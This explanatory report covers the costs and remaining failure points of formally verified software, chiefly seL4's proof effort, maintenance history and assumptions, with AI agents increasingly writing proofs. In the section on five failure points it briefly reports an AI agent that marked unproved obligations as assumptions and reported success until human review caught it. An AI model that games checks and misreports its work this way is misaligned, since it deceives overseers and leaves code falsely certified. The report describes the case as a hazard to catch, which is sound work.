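# The cost and remaining failures of formally verified software, and what they mean for AI infrastructure

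## What a formally verified system is and what its proof assumes

A formally verified system is software that comes with a machine-checkable mathematical proof that it does what a written description requires. The best-known examples are seL4, an operating-system kernel (the part of an operating system with full control of the hardware), and CompCert, a compiler for the C language. For decades, specialists wrote these proofs largely by hand, and the expense limited formal verification to small, critical programs. AI systems now write many such proofs, which raises the question of how much of the software around AI models could also be verified, and what would still go wrong if it were.

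Testing checks a program on some inputs, while a proof covers all of them, although it establishes only the statement someone chose to prove. A routine that sorts ten 32-bit numbers has 2^320 possible inputs. That is far too many to test, but a proof of about a page can cover them all.

### Specification, proof and checker

That statement is the specification, a precise mathematical description of what the program must do. A program is functionally correct when its behaviour always matches its specification, which requires much more than not crashing. In *seL4*, Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues (2009) describe functional correctness as being able to predict how their kernel will behave in every possible situation.

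In a proof assistant such as Isabelle, Rocq (formerly Coq) or Lean, a person or an AI system writes the proof step by step while the assistant shows what remains to be proved. The assistant's small core, called the proof checker, then accepts or rejects the finished proof. *QED at Large* (2020), a survey of the field, covers only assistants whose proofs a small checker can verify, a condition known as the de Bruijn criterion.

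A sound proof checker rejects any invalid proof, whether a person or a language model wrote it, so nobody has to trust the proof's author. Ho, Fournet and colleagues (2026) rely on this in *Scaling Verification of Cryptographic Software with Aeneas, Rust, and Lean*, where AI agents write the proofs for SymCrypt, Microsoft's cryptographic library. A reviewer has to read the specification and the theorems about the library's public interface, but can skip the proofs and intermediate lemmas, which leaves much less to read in a development of 237,000 lines of Lean.

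An automated verifier such as Dafny, Verus or F* requires less proof-writing. The programmer states what must hold before a function runs, what must hold afterwards, and what stays true on each pass through a loop. The tool turns these conditions into logical formulas, called proof obligations, and sends most of them to an automatic solver. Philipp (2026), in *The Prover Is the Judge*, had AI agents write security software this way in SPARK, a dialect of the Ada language. The project's verifier discharged 49,280 obligations. Two were too hard for the solvers, one of them an identity about transposing bits in the AES cipher, so the agents proved those in Isabelle. Relying on solvers makes the results somewhat less trustworthy, because a solver is a large program and verifiers commonly accept its answers without a separate check.

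### A sorting function

Suppose a team wants a verified function that sorts a list of numbers, and its specification says only that the output must be in ascending order, meaning out[i] ≤ out[j] for any two positions i < j. A function that ignores its input and returns an empty list satisfies this specification, because an empty list has no pair of elements that could be out of order.

A specification for sorting is still too weak if it requires only that the output be in ascending order and as long as the input. *Another classic mis-specification*, a slide from a University of Washington course, gives a loop that meets both requirements by overwriting an array of n items with the numbers 1 to n.

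The specification lacks a clause requiring the output to be a rearrangement of the input, in which each value occurs exactly as often as it does in the input. Adding this clause leaves only one correct output for any list of numbers. For example, [3, 1, 3] must become [1, 3, 3].

Insertion sort, a simple sorting method, can be proved correct by induction on the length of the list. The method sets the first item aside, sorts the rest the same way, and inserts the item where it belongs. The proof uses two lemmas about the insertion step. The first is that inserting x into an ascending list gives an ascending list, and the second is that the new list holds exactly the old items plus x. The empty list is already sorted, and if the method is correct for n items, the two lemmas show that it is correct for n + 1.

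The theorem rules out lost, added or misordered items in lists of any length, including edge cases that testers look for, such as repeated values.

The specification's two clauses, that the output is in ascending order and that it contains the same items as the input, don't limit running time. A function that tries every ordering of its input until it finds an ascending one satisfies both, but on 20 items, at a billion orderings a second, it could take 77 years. The clauses don't limit memory use either, and real verified systems have failed for lack of such a limit. *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) describes a crash in Verdi, a verified system that keeps copies of data consistent across several servers. A recursive list function, generated from proved code, ran out of stack memory when a recovering server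 had fallen more than 500,000 requests behind. A cryptographic routine can also return the right answer but reveal its key through how long it takes, and Philipp points out that no functional proof detects this. And if the list holds records sorted by one field, records with the same value in that field may come out in any order unless a further clause forbids it.

Properties that the main proof does not cover can be specified and established separately. For example, Klein, Andronick and colleagues (2014), in *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel*, report upper bounds on the running time of seL4's system calls, based on a separate analysis of the machine code.

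### From a design to running code

Two clauses are enough to specify sorting, but an operating-system kernel needs a far longer specification, usually an abstract model that describes the effect of each operation and leaves out how the code achieves it. The proof then shows that the code does only what the model allows, a property called refinement. In *From a Verified Kernel Towards Verified Systems*, Klein states the seL4 theorem in terms of sets, with every possible behaviour of the C code contained in the behaviours of the abstract specification. The team proved it in two stages, one relating the abstract specification to a detailed design and the other relating that design to the C code. Because containment is transitive, the two stages together prove the theorem.

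Refinement lets people prove many properties about the short model and conclude that they also hold for the code, but this doesn't work for secrecy. Suppose the model lets the sorting function put equal records in either order. Code that chooses the order according to a stored password refines that model but leaks the password. Klein and colleagues had to remove this kind of freedom from seL4's specification before they could prove confidentiality.

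When someone calls a product "verified", it matters a great deal whether the proof covers a model of the code, the source code or the compiled machine code. According to Klein, earlier kernel projects, including the INTEGRITY kernel with its high-grade security certificate, proved theorems about a model and connected it to the C code by means other than proof. Such a proof can miss a mistake a programmer makes when turning the design into C. A proof about the source code catches that mistake but still relies on the compiler. A proof about the compiled machine code removes that reliance, and seL4 has one for some of its configurations.

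Even that proof is about a mathematical description of a processor. Murray and van Oorschot (2018) argue in *BP* that a proof can only establish properties of a formal model, and that whether the deployed system behaves like the model is an empirical question. Claiming that the deployed system is secure therefore requires other evidence in addition to the proof.

### The trusted computing base

The trusted computing base is everything that must be right for the proof to hold but that nobody has proved. The line between code under checked proofs and code that people merely trust is the verification boundary. Take a program that reads names from a file, sorts them with a proved function and prints them. Its trusted computing base has these layers, from top to bottom:

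| Layer | In the sorting program | Example of a fault |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | The two clauses, plus a definition of "ascending" for names | The definition follows character codes, so "Zoe" precedes "adam" |
| Shim: unproved code that connects proved code to the network, disk or operating system | The code that reads the file and prints the list | The last line disappears if the file lacks a final line break |
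| Verifier | The proof assistant or automated verifier, and the scripts that run it | The tool accepts a false statement |
| Compiler | The translator from source code to machine code | The machine code omits a comparison |
| Runtime | Operating system, memory manager, libraries | Memory runs out halfway through |
| Hardware | Processor and memory chips | A stored bit flips |

A good project publishes a list of what its proof assumes. seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* lists the assumptions that about 340 lines of assembly code on ARM processors and about 1,200 lines of start-up code are correct, that the cache is managed correctly, and that devices able to write to memory without going through the processor do not misbehave. It advises anyone who worries about the proof to worry about these assumptions instead.

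Verifying more layers of a system shrinks its trusted computing base but never eliminates it. A verified compiler removes most of the compiler layer from the base. *Granite* (2026) does something similar for hardware, using a machine-checked proof to show that a processor design satisfies a contract of about 700 lines. The proof removes the processor design from the base, but the contract remains, along with a model of the memory system and the program that prints the circuit in a hardware language.

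### Five places where a verified system can still fail

1. Wrong specification. The code matches the statement, and the statement is not what its users needed. In Philipp's program for SSH, a protocol for secure remote login, an agent swapped two fields in the formula for session keys. Every proof obligation went through, since none of them covered the formula, and the error surfaced only when the program exchanged encrypted data with OpenSSH, an independent implementation. A specification can also be true and too narrow. Lim, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-QED*, construct a small library with a correct proof for a client that reads from it once, although a client that reads twice can run past the end of the data.

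2. Unproved code. The fault lies in the shim or elsewhere outside the boundary. Verdi's developers assumed that a single read from the network returns a whole request, and Fonseca and colleagues found that the server crashed when a request arrived in pieces. Deployment can widen this gap. *Access Control as Verified Parse Constraints* (2026) describes a system that runs on seL4, and admits in its list of assumptions that the deployed version includes unverified start-up code and drivers and is not the fully verified configuration.

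3. False assumption about the environment. The theorem holds in the model and the world differs from it. Hardware models normally assume that a memory cell changes only when a program writes to it. Row-hammer attacks, which flip bits by accessing neighbouring cells at high speed, violate that. Operators can break assumptions as well: Murray and van Oorschot note that seL4's confidentiality theorem requires device interrupts to be off, so a system that needs them falls outside the theorem.

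4. Faulty tool. A proof checker or verifier may have a soundness bug, a fault that lets it accept a false statement, or a compiler may turn correct source into wrong machine code. Failures also occur in the plumbing around the logic. When Fonseca and colleagues interrupted a run of Dafny, it reported that the files had no errors, because a component underneath it mishandled the interruption.

5. Proof never checked. Here the tool may be sound, but nobody ran it to the end, or someone told it to skip a step. The build script of IronFleet, another of the systems that Fonseca and colleagues examined, misread the output after a solver crash and then reported any program as verified, including programs that asserted a plain falsehood. The commoner form is the admitted proof, a statement that someone has told the tool to accept without a proof. One of Philipp's agents, unable to discharge some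 obligations, marked them as assumptions and reported success. Human review caught it.

Software can do much to address the last two. A second checker can re-examine a finished proof, and a search can list every admitted statement. Neither method can detect a wrong specification because, as Klein and colleagues observe, the idea of "the right system" exists in people's heads and is not a formal object. Tests and further theorems can raise confidence in the specification, but someone who knows what the software is for still has to read the specification.

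### Three kinds of cost

Verification costs money at three points: writing the specification, writing the first proof, and keeping the proof valid as the code changes. For the sorting function, the specification is two clauses, which are quick to write but easy to get wrong. The first proof takes two lemmas and an induction. If someone later replaces insertion sort with merge sort because it is faster, the specification stays the same, but both lemmas about insertion become useless and most of the proof needs rewriting, even though the function still returns exactly the same lists.

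Klein and colleagues report that the abstract specification of seL4 took about four person-months and the proof specific to that kernel took 11 person-years (a person-year is one person's work for one year). Each later modification required them to re-establish every proof it affected. Murray and van Oorschot call this brittleness, because changing one line of code can invalidate large amounts of reasoning.

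AI has reduced the work of writing and repairing proofs more than the work of writing specifications. Early in their project, Ho and colleagues needed about six months to verify one mathematical component of ML-KEM, an encryption standard designed to withstand quantum computers. By September 2026, an agent took about a week, plus a few days of human review, to formalise, implement and verify a whole additional algorithm. They don't calculate a productivity gain from this comparison because their tools also improved over the same period. Agents also do much of the work of repairing proofs when code changes. Experts still need to design and review the specifications.

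Lim and colleagues argue that the bottleneck has shifted from how to prove things to what to prove. These problems are harder to separate than that suggests, because a better specification usually takes more work to prove. If a library's specification covers every legitimate client, rather than just a client that reads once, the prover has to reason about call sequences of any length and all the state the library keeps between calls.

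## Effort records: what the first proof of a system has cost

The best-documented first proof is that of seL4, whose kernel consists of about 8,700 lines of C and 600 lines of assembly code. The team finished the functional correctness proof in July 2009, by which time it ran to about 200,000 lines of Isabelle. Klein and colleagues (2014) put the effort at 2.2 person-years for the kernel and 20.5 for the proof:

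| Work | Person-years |
|---|---|
| Kernel prototype in Haskell, including design, documentation and testing | 2.0 |
| Kernel in C | 0.2 |
| General proof tools, libraries and language frameworks | 9 |
| Abstract specification and detailed design in Isabelle | 0.5 |
| First refinement proof, from abstract specification to detailed design | 8 |
| Second refinement proof, from detailed design to C | 3 |
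| Total | 22.7 |

The programmers first wrote the kernel in Haskell, a functional language that makes side effects explicit. A tool translated this prototype into Isabelle, where it served as the detailed design. The programmers then rewrote the prototype by hand in C. Writing the prototype first seems to have saved work. SLOCCount, a program that estimates development effort from line counts, predicts 4 person-years for a kernel of this size, and a team in Karlsruhe needed about 6 for Pistachio, a similar kernel with no proof.

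The first refinement proof took almost three times as much effort as the second because it contained nearly all the invariants. An invariant is a condition that every kernel operation has to preserve, for example that the backward links in a list of waiting threads point to the right entries. To prove this one, the team had to show that no pointer operation anywhere in the kernel could damage the list. Invariants took 80% of the effort in the first proof, and matching the design to the abstract specification took the rest. Similarly, a UCLA group that tried to verify a version of Unix in the 1970s had finished 90% of the specification but only 20% of the implementation proofs after 5 person-years.

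### Which total to quote

Published totals for seL4 range from 11 to 25 person-years, mostly because they count different things. The two refinement proofs took 11 person-years. Adding the general tools and the specifications brings the total to about 20, the figure in *QED at Large*, and adding the kernel itself brings it to 22.7.

The other pair of figures, 25 and 12 person-years, comes from Klein's 2010 paper. The 25 include exploratory work and models that the team later dropped, and about 12 went into verifying the kernel itself. *Proof Statistics*, a page by Trustworthy Systems, the group behind seL4, also gives 25 for design, documentation, implementation and verification together. The discarded work probably explains most of the gap between 25 and 22.7.

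By 2015, an online article had stated that seL4's method cost about 25 times as much as developing a system with no verification, testing or quality assurance. On the project's mailing list, Toby Murray (2015), a member of the seL4 team, suggested that this ratio came from comparing the raw total of around 25 person-years that people used to quote with the roughly one person-year someone might need to write a small kernel with no assurance. He recommended the 2014 paper as the authoritative source.

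Even that paper describes its figures for the correctness proof as rough, conservative estimates. The team reviewed every contributor's effort week by week only for some of the later proofs, which covered an optimised path for messages, several security properties, the compiled machine code and a language for describing access rights. These took about 8.5 person-years, bringing the total for everything the team had built and proved by the end of 2012 to about 31 person-years.

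The size of the proof also depends on what is counted. Dividing 200,000 lines of proof by 8,700 lines of C gives a proof-to-code ratio of about 23. Excluding the 1,200 lines of start-up code that the team did not verify raises the ratio to about 27. Counting only the 165,000 lines of the two refinement proofs, against all 8,700 lines of C, gives 19. *Experience Report* (Klein, Derrin and Elphinstone, 2009) gives the proof's length as more than 150,000 lines. *QED at Large* gives 480,000 lines for 2014, but that includes specifications and proofs added after 2009, so dividing it by the size of the 2009 kernel would give a meaningless ratio of 55.

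### Dollars per line

In 2014, Klein and colleagues converted the whole 22.7 person-years into $362 per line of code. In 2010, Klein had given about $700 per line for 25 person-years, and just under $350 for the 12 spent on the kernel proof. Most of the drop from $700 to $362 comes from a lower assumed price of labour. Multiplied by 8,700 lines, the 2010 figures imply roughly $244,000 per person-year and the 2014 figure roughly $139,000. The $362 is close to the earlier $350 for the kernel proof because it covers nearly twice as many person-years at a little over half the rate.

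Applying both rates to the 2014 effort data gives the following costs per line of C:

| What the cost covers | Person-years | At $139,000 a year | At $244,000 a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel without a proof | 2.2 | $35 | $60 |
| Two refinement proofs | 11 | $175 | $310 |
| Kernel, specifications, proofs and tools | 22.7 | $362 | $640 |

Later writers have quoted these numbers loosely. *Mathematically Verified Software Kernels* (Potts, Bourquin and colleagues, 2014) puts the current cost of formally verified critical code at $200 to $400 per line, and describes the $362 as the cost of the correctness proof, although that figure also covers the kernel. Three of the paper's authors worked for General Dynamics, which sold a related kernel, and the other three had helped build seL4. Gernot Heiser, who led the seL4 research group, gave a total of less than $400 in the microkerneldude post *Verified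 software can (and will) be cheaper than buggy stuff* (2016). He said the figure left out one-off investment in tools, but the 2014 calculation includes 9 person-years of such investment.

The seL4 team compares its costs with $1,000 per line, which it calls an industry rule of thumb for software certified at level 6 of the Common Criteria, an international scheme for security evaluation with seven levels. On that basis Trustworthy Systems estimates that a conventional process would have cost $8.7 million for seL4. (The team's 2009 paper printed the figure as $10,000, a typing error that the 2014 paper corrects.)

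This rule of thumb goes back to one vendor, Green Hills Software, which sells the INTEGRITY kernel. Klein's source in 2010 was a conference paper by one of its employees, *SDR Security Threats in an Open Source World* (Hart, 2004). Hart argued that Linux was unsuitable for military radios, partly because validating so much code would cost too much, and wrote that the cost of validating INTEGRITY approached $1,000 per line. The company had by then completed a flight-safety certification, but the Common Criteria evaluation was still under way. Six months before Hart's paper, Green Hills Software (2004) had issued a press release attacking the use of Linux in defence systems. It put the cost of a thorough security evaluation at "over $1,000 per source code line", again extrapolating from flight safety.

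Both parties had reason to favor a high certification cost, since it made Linux look impossible to certify, which helped Green Hills, and later made seL4's proof look cheap. The two costs also cover different work. Klein conceded in 2010 that the comparison was not entirely fair, because a Common Criteria evaluation mostly addresses security properties rather than functional correctness, and verification is only one part of certification. The $362 includes no certification. It is plausible that proving a small kernel costs no more than certifying one conventionally, but the numbers are too weak to support a saving of almost two-thirds.

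The comparison with ordinary software is less favourable. The total of 22.7 person-years is more than five times SLOCCount's estimate of 4 for a conventionally engineered kernel. *Provably Trustworthy Systems*, by Klein, Andronick and colleagues, also gives a factor of about five. The 2014 paper concludes that verified software costs only about twice as much, but this relies on a forecast that a second kernel, verified by the same method with the tools already in place, would need 6 person-years of proof and 2 of development.

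### Defects found along the way

Part of this effort went into finding mistakes. During the first refinement proof, the seL4 team made about 300 changes to the abstract specification and 200 to the detailed design. About half of them related to bugs in the algorithms or the design, such as missing checks on user input, or a side effect that broke an invariant partway through an operation. The rest only made the proof easier.

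Before most of the work on the C code proof began, student projects and work on an x86 version had exposed 16 defects in the code. The proof exposed another 144. Most were typing errors, misreadings of the design, or places that a programmer had forgotten to update after a change. For instance, the interrupt controller on ARM processors returns 0xFF when no interrupt is active, but in one place the code checked for a null value instead. Many of these defects could crash the kernel or open a security hole, even though their causes were trivial. None involved a faulty algorithm, because the first refinement proof had already removed those from the design.

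The 160 defects amount to about 18 per thousand lines of C, and the team found roughly one for each person-week of work on the second refinement proof. Nobody knows how many good testing would have caught, since the C code had seen only light use by then. The detailed design gives some indication, because the team still found a surprising number of typing errors in it during the first refinement proof, even though they had tested it relatively well in its Haskell form.

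The team found fewer problems in later proofs. When it verified the optimised path for messages, it found a few corner cases that the code mishandled, and the extra checks raised the time to send a message from 224 processor cycles to 259. Further optimisation brought that back to 227. In the proof about the compiled machine code, the team found no compiler errors that mattered.

The correctness proof also reduced the work needed for later proofs. Proving integrity, which means that no program can change data without permission, took 7.4 person-months, including a supporting proof about how access rights spread. Because of refinement, the team only had to reason about the abstract specification, and it estimates that working on the code directly would have taken about ten times as long. Proving confidentiality, which first required changes to the specification, took 40.7 person-months.

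### Other verified systems

Few other projects have published comparable numbers. For the CompCert compiler, Xavier Leroy reported in 2009 about 42,000 lines of Rocq and three person-years of work. The compiler itself made up 14% of those lines, definitions of the programming languages 10%, and the proof 76%. Verdi's main application is an implementation of Raft, an algorithm that keeps several servers in agreement. IronFleet comprises two distributed systems written in Dafny, one that replicates a service across servers and one that stores data under keys. Hawblitzel, Howell and colleagues proved both safety (the systems never give a wrong answer) and liveness (they eventually answer). BilbyFs is a file system for flash memory from the group that built seL4.

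| System | Code | Proof | Proof-to-code ratio | Person-years | Tool | Property proved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| seL4, 2009 | 8,700 lines of C | 200,000 lines | 23 | 20.5, plus 2.2 for the kernel | Isabelle | C code does only what the abstract specification allows |
| CompCert, 2009 | About 6,000 lines of Rocq | About 32,000 lines | About 5 | About 3 in all | Rocq | Compiled program behaves as the source program allows |
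| IronFleet, 2015 | 5,114 lines of Dafny | 39,253 lines | 7.7 | 3.7 in all | Dafny | Safety and liveness of two distributed systems |
| Verdi's Raft, 2016 | About 500 lines of Rocq | About 50,000 lines | About 100 | – | Rocq | Replicated servers behave like a single one |
| BilbyFs, 2016 | 500 lines of Cogent, for two operations | 7,500 lines | 15 | 0.6 per 1,000 lines | Isabelle | Functional correctness of the two operations |

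The ratio of proof to code is a poor way to rank these projects. A line of Rocq or Dafny usually does more than a line of C, so programs written in those languages have fewer lines and higher ratios. The 200,000 lines for seL4 include libraries and automatically generated proofs. Some properties are also harder to prove than others. Raft takes few lines to write down, but its correctness depends on what every server may have done after any combination of crashes and lost messages, and the Verdi proof needed 90 invariants.

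### How automation changes the ratio

IronFleet's replication system can be compared more closely with Verdi's Raft, because the two do much the same job. The IronFleet system has about 2,900 lines of code and about 20,000 lines of proof, not counting shared libraries. About 7,900 of the proof lines are for liveness, which Verdi's developers did not prove. Dafny's automatic solver probably accounts for much of the difference in proof length, though the algorithms and the structure of the proofs differ too.

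The solver helps most where a proof consists of many similar cases. The replication system has ten kinds of action, and the team had to show that each sends and receives messages in an acceptable order. The team stated the lemma's assumption and conclusion in one line each, and Dafny proved all ten cases and their subcases without further help. In a proof assistant, someone has to write out such cases or write a program that generates them.

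In IronFleet, the ratio of proof to code depends on the layer. Proving that the code follows the protocol design took 3.6 lines of proof per line of code. More than half of the proof is about the design itself, for which the team had to invent the invariants.

Automation also created work. A solver given every definition in a large system can search for hours without finding a proof, so the team hid most definitions and revealed them only where a proof needed them. The team also modified Dafny to limit how often the solver may expand a recursive function. Checking everything in sequence took 395 minutes, but the build system spread the work over many cloud machines, so programmers rarely waited more than eight minutes.

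Reusable proofs also mattered. The team spent a person-month on a verified library that converted the replication system's messages to and from bytes. It was dissatisfied with the result and spent several more weeks on a general version. The team then added the parts specific to the replication system in two hours.

A compiler generated part of the proof for the BilbyFs file system. BilbyFs is written in Cogent, a restricted functional language whose compiler produces C code together with an Isabelle proof that the C code matches the source. People then had to reason only about the Cogent program, where they did not have to check, for example, whether two objects overlap in memory. According to microkerneldude, the effort was 0.6 person-years per thousand lines, compared with 1.4 for seL4.

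*Provably Trustworthy Systems* claims a more cautious saving of a third to a half. The proof covered only two of the file system's operations at that point, and the rest might have required further invariants. A file system also divides into parts more easily than a microkernel does, so some of the saving does not come from Cogent. The language has no loops or recursion, so programmers have to write code that needs them in C and verify it by hand.

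### Predicting the effort

The seL4 group has used its own records to look for a way to estimate the effort a proof will take. *Productivity for proof engineering* (Staples, Jeffery and colleagues, 2014) examines nine projects connected with seL4 and compares the person-weeks spent on each with the lines of proof script produced. Effort rose almost linearly with proof length, both for projects and for individuals. In the version of the analysis in *Provably Trustworthy Systems*, differences in size account for 91% of the variation in effort between projects. This relationship is useful for tracking a project under way, but a manager can't use it at the start, when nobody knows how long the proof will be.

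A manager may have a specification at the start of a project. Matichuk, Murray and colleagues (2015), in *Empirical study towards a leading indicator for cost of formal software verification*, therefore looked for a link between the size of a statement and the length of its proof. Their sample contained 15,018 lemmas and about 215,000 lines of proof, from four parts of the seL4 work and the two largest software verifications in the Archive of Formal Proofs, a public library of Isabelle developments. They measured a statement's size by the number of distinct definitions it involves, and found that proof length grew with the square of that number.

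A quadratic relationship between the number of definitions and proof length means that if a statement involving 50 definitions needs 200 lines of proof, one involving 100 needs about 800. Two separate statements of 50 definitions each would need only 400 lines in total, which is one reason to expect software made of independent parts to take less work to verify.

The quadratic curve explained 94% of the variation in proof length for the largest set of seL4 invariants and 69% for JinjaThreads, a formal model of Java with threads. Its steepness also differed widely between projects, so a manager can't apply one project's curve to the next. People often state lemmas in more detail than necessary, and in most cases the correlation is much weaker unless one ignores the definitions that the proof never uses. Matichuk and colleagues could identify those definitions because they had the finished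 proofs, but someone making an estimate in advance would have to guess which ones they were.

Another group later tried the same method on about 200 entries in the Archive of Formal Proofs. A quadratic curve fitted only about 50 of them well, although the best fits included many software verification entries.

In another study, the seL4 group compared the formal specification of each kernel function with its C code. The lengths of the two were closely related, with correlations of about 0.9. Function points, a standard industrial measure of how much a program does, hardly correlated with code length.

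Combined, the three results suggest that effort grows with the square of the size of the specification, and hence of the code. If so, verifying a system ten times as large as seL4 would take a hundred times the effort, or about 1,100 person-years for the proof alone. That extrapolation goes well beyond the evidence. Matichuk and colleagues measured individual lemmas, and a larger system may have more lemmas rather than larger ones. *Provably Trustworthy Systems* acknowledges that the three studies did not measure quite the same things, and that two of the three relationships have little support outside seL4.

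### What effort records leave out

These numbers come from a few projects, whose teams often included the people who designed the methods. In 2010, Klein forecast that a similar kernel would take the same team 8 to 10 person-years. Hawblitzel and colleagues noticed a distinct learning curve among developers who had never written verified code, but they did not measure it. A company that had to hire and train its own specialists would spend more, but no one has published how much more.

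Research effort is hard to separate from production effort. The seL4 team attributes 9 of its 20.5 person-years to general tools, which later projects can reuse. IronFleet's 3.7 person-years cover two systems and the invention of the method behind them, with no breakdown. Verifying another system of the same kind could take close to the average effort for those two, or well below it if much of the 3.7 person-years went into research.

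All of these teams wrote new code with the proof in mind. Klein and colleagues kept concurrency in seL4 to a minimum by verifying only a single-processor version and switching off interrupts during most kernel operations. They also banned some common features of C, including calls through function pointers and taking the address of a local variable. The verifiers could ask the programmers to rearrange code that was awkward to reason about. Verifying an existing program means either taking its code as it is or rewriting it first, and the seL4 figures are no guide to the cost of either.

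Person-years also don't measure what a team gives up to make the proof feasible. The peak throughput of IronFleet's replication system was within a factor of 2.4 of an unverified competitor's. The system also lacked features such as recovery from a crash that wipes a machine's memory, which would have required new verification techniques. For seL4 the sacrifice was small. The verified version sent a message in 227 cycles, against 188 for the fastest unverified version.

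Failed projects rarely publish how much effort they took. Verisoft XT, a German project, set out to verify Hyper-V, Microsoft's software for running several operating systems on one machine. It eventually abandoned that proof and demonstrated some of its techniques on a small, idealised program instead. Because the table omits such attempts, the average effort for successful projects understates what a team should expect to need when it doesn't yet know whether its system can be verified.

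## Change histories: what it costs to keep a system verified

A proof applies to one version of a program, so after an edit someone has to recheck the proof and often repair it. The seL4 team has done this since 2009, and its records are the best evidence of how much work this maintenance takes.

### How a change to the code breaks a proof

In the design that Klein and colleagues described in 2010, seL4 keeps a queue of threads for each priority level. To choose the next thread, the kernel searches the queues from the highest priority down until it finds one that can run. Suppose a programmer speeds this up with a bitmap, which has one bit for each priority, so that the kernel can jump straight to the highest queue with a thread in it. The edit might take a few dozen lines of code, but it affects the proof in many places:

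1. The shortcut works only if each bit equals 1 exactly when its queue contains a thread. This is a new invariant.
2. The functions that add threads to a queue or remove them now write to the bitmap too. Any lemma stating that they change only the queue has become false, so someone has to restate and reprove it.
3. Every function that starts, stops or reprioritises a thread calls these queue functions. Its own proof used the old lemmas and now has to establish the new invariant as well.
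4. Operations unrelated to scheduling need a proof that they leave the queues and the bitmap alone. Automation can often supply this, but not always.
5. The lemma about choosing a thread needs a new proof, which uses the invariant to show that the shortcut finds the same thread as the search.

The abstract specification lets the scheduler pick any runnable thread, so the specification and the proofs that rely only on it stay the same. seL4 did adopt an optimisation of this kind. *seL4 verification* (McInerney, 2024) lists it among the changes that the proofs have accommodated over the years.

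An edit inside one function that leaves its behaviour unchanged takes much less work to re-verify. Other proofs rely on the lemma describing the function, not on its code, so only that lemma needs a new proof.

### What each kind of change cost

Klein and colleagues reported in 2014 what several changes had cost them:

| Change | Programming | Re-verification |
|---|---|---|
| Small local optimisation | About 1 day | 2–3 person-days |
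| New system call that runs a fixed sequence of existing calls | 1 day | Under a quarter of a person-month |
| Optimised path for messages | – | 5 person-months |
| Interrupts, page tables and address spaces | Several person-months | 18–24 person-months |
| Reply capabilities | – | About 12 person-months |
| Deterministic abstract specification | Almost no change to the C code | 18.5 person-months |

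The amount of code changed is a poor predictor of re-verification effort. Adding interrupts, page tables and address spaces modified 12% of the existing Haskell code and added another 37%, yet re-verification took only 32% of the time the proof had already taken. The old invariants needed only minor adjustments. Most of the work came from new invariants, which the team had to prove for the whole kernel, not just the new features.

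Adding reply capabilities affected less than 5% of the kernel's code but took 17% as much proof effort as the original verification. A capability is a token that gives a program a particular right, and a reply capability lets the receiver of a message answer it once. The kernel creates it when the message arrives and deletes it after use. Before this change, the kernel had created and deleted capabilities only in carefully restricted operations, because both actions are safe only under many conditions. The team now had to prove those conditions on many new paths through the code. Some did not hold, so the team had to write special-case proofs or change invariants and then reprove them for the whole kernel.

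Proofs can also need repair when the code hardly changes. The confidentiality proof required removing the free choices from the abstract specification, which meant repairing the correctness proof. That repair accounted for much of the 18.5 person-months.

These are rough figures. Klein and colleagues say that they cannot quantify the effort of changes in general, and the two code changes that took the most effort happened before they finished the original proof. The team also chose which changes to attempt and avoided those that fitted the design badly.

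Verification saves some maintenance work too. In one case, a known invariant let the team reduce an optimisation from about 20 lines to one. The team also hasn't had to fix implementation bugs in the verified code, and such bugs are a frequent reason for changing ordinary software.

### seL4 since 2009

The team has changed seL4 mostly to add features, simplify interfaces and improve performance, according to Gerwin Klein (2015) on the project's mailing list. It has also changed the proofs to cover new properties, automate more steps and make maintenance easier. Klein called predicting how much work a re-proof will take "a bit of a black art". He said many cases are easy, but a change to something central can invalidate much of the proof.

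Supporting new processors has also taken a lot of work. The original proof covered a 32-bit Arm processor. *Resurrecting seL4's WCET Analysis* (Sillitoe, 2026) dates the proofs for 64-bit x86 to 2018, RISC-V to 2020 and 64-bit Arm to 2024. A port changes how the kernel manages memory and saves the state of a running program, which can require new methods of proof. For example, the security proofs for 64-bit Arm had to deal with virtual processors and floating-point units for the first time. The kernel loads their contents into physical registers, where data can remain after the kernel switches to another program. *seL4 Summit 2026 Abstracts* (seL4 Foundation, 2026) says this required novel proof techniques.

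The largest new feature is support for mixed-criticality systems (MCS), in which critical real-time tasks share a processor with less important ones. The kernel gives each task a budget of processor time. McInerney reports that MCS added about 15% to the code, introduced new kernel objects, made many existing functions much longer and affected old invariants.

One loop shows why this was difficult. A task receives its budget in instalments called refills, and the first refill must be at least twice the kernel's own worst-case running time. If the first refill is too small, the kernel keeps merging refills until it reaches that minimum. The loop is certain to end only if the task's total budget is at least the minimum, so the verifiers had to add a system-wide invariant about budgets.

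Klein's 2016 talk, *Provably Trustworthy Systems*, already included MCS in the verification roadmap, but the proof of functional correctness was not finished until 2026, and then only for RISC-V. This was still earlier than expected. In March 2026, Heiser wrote in *IEEE Reliability Magazine* that he expected it in 2027, and the seL4 Foundation's *Development Roadmap* gave the third quarter of that year.

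Part of the delay was due to a lack of funding. Klein wrote in 2015 that anyone who wanted a verified feature or port outside the team's own plans had to bring enough funding. In 2019, Gernot Heiser listed the RISC-V security proofs and the whole proof chain for 64-bit Arm as wanted but unfunded. By 2022, Proofcraft, a company founded by leaders of the seL4 verification, had funding for the invariants of the 64-bit Arm port but not for its two refinement proofs. When the seL4 Foundation appealed for money to finish the MCS proof, it reported that a member company's donation had paid for one step, which set up theorems for about 500 C functions. Governments have since paid for some of the work. McInerney credits Britain's National Cyber Security Centre for the 64-bit Arm proofs, and the US defence research agency DARPA is supporting the port of the MCS proof to 64-bit Arm.

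The current state, from the seL4 Foundation's *Verified Configurations* and the more recent seL4 Foundation's *seL4 News*, is as follows:

| Configuration | Functional correctness | Integrity and confidentiality |
|---|---|---|
| 32-bit Arm | Proved | Proved |
| 32-bit Arm with virtualisation | Proved | Not listed |
| 64-bit Arm | Proved | Proved; confidentiality completed in 2026 |
| 64-bit RISC-V | Proved; optimised message path listed as in progress | Proved |
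| 64-bit x86 | Proved, without the optimised message path | Not listed |
| MCS on RISC-V | Proved in 2026 | Not listed |
| MCS on 64-bit Arm | Port planned | Not listed |
| More than one processor core | In progress | – |

The seL4 proofs do not cover start-up code, debugging interfaces or the hardware that controls devices' access to memory. The list of verified configurations includes a machine-code proof only for 32-bit Arm, although *seL4 on RISC-V verified to binary code* (2021) announced one for RISC-V. For multicore machines, the project plans to run a separate kernel on each core and, according to its roadmap, to finish verifying that setup in late 2028.

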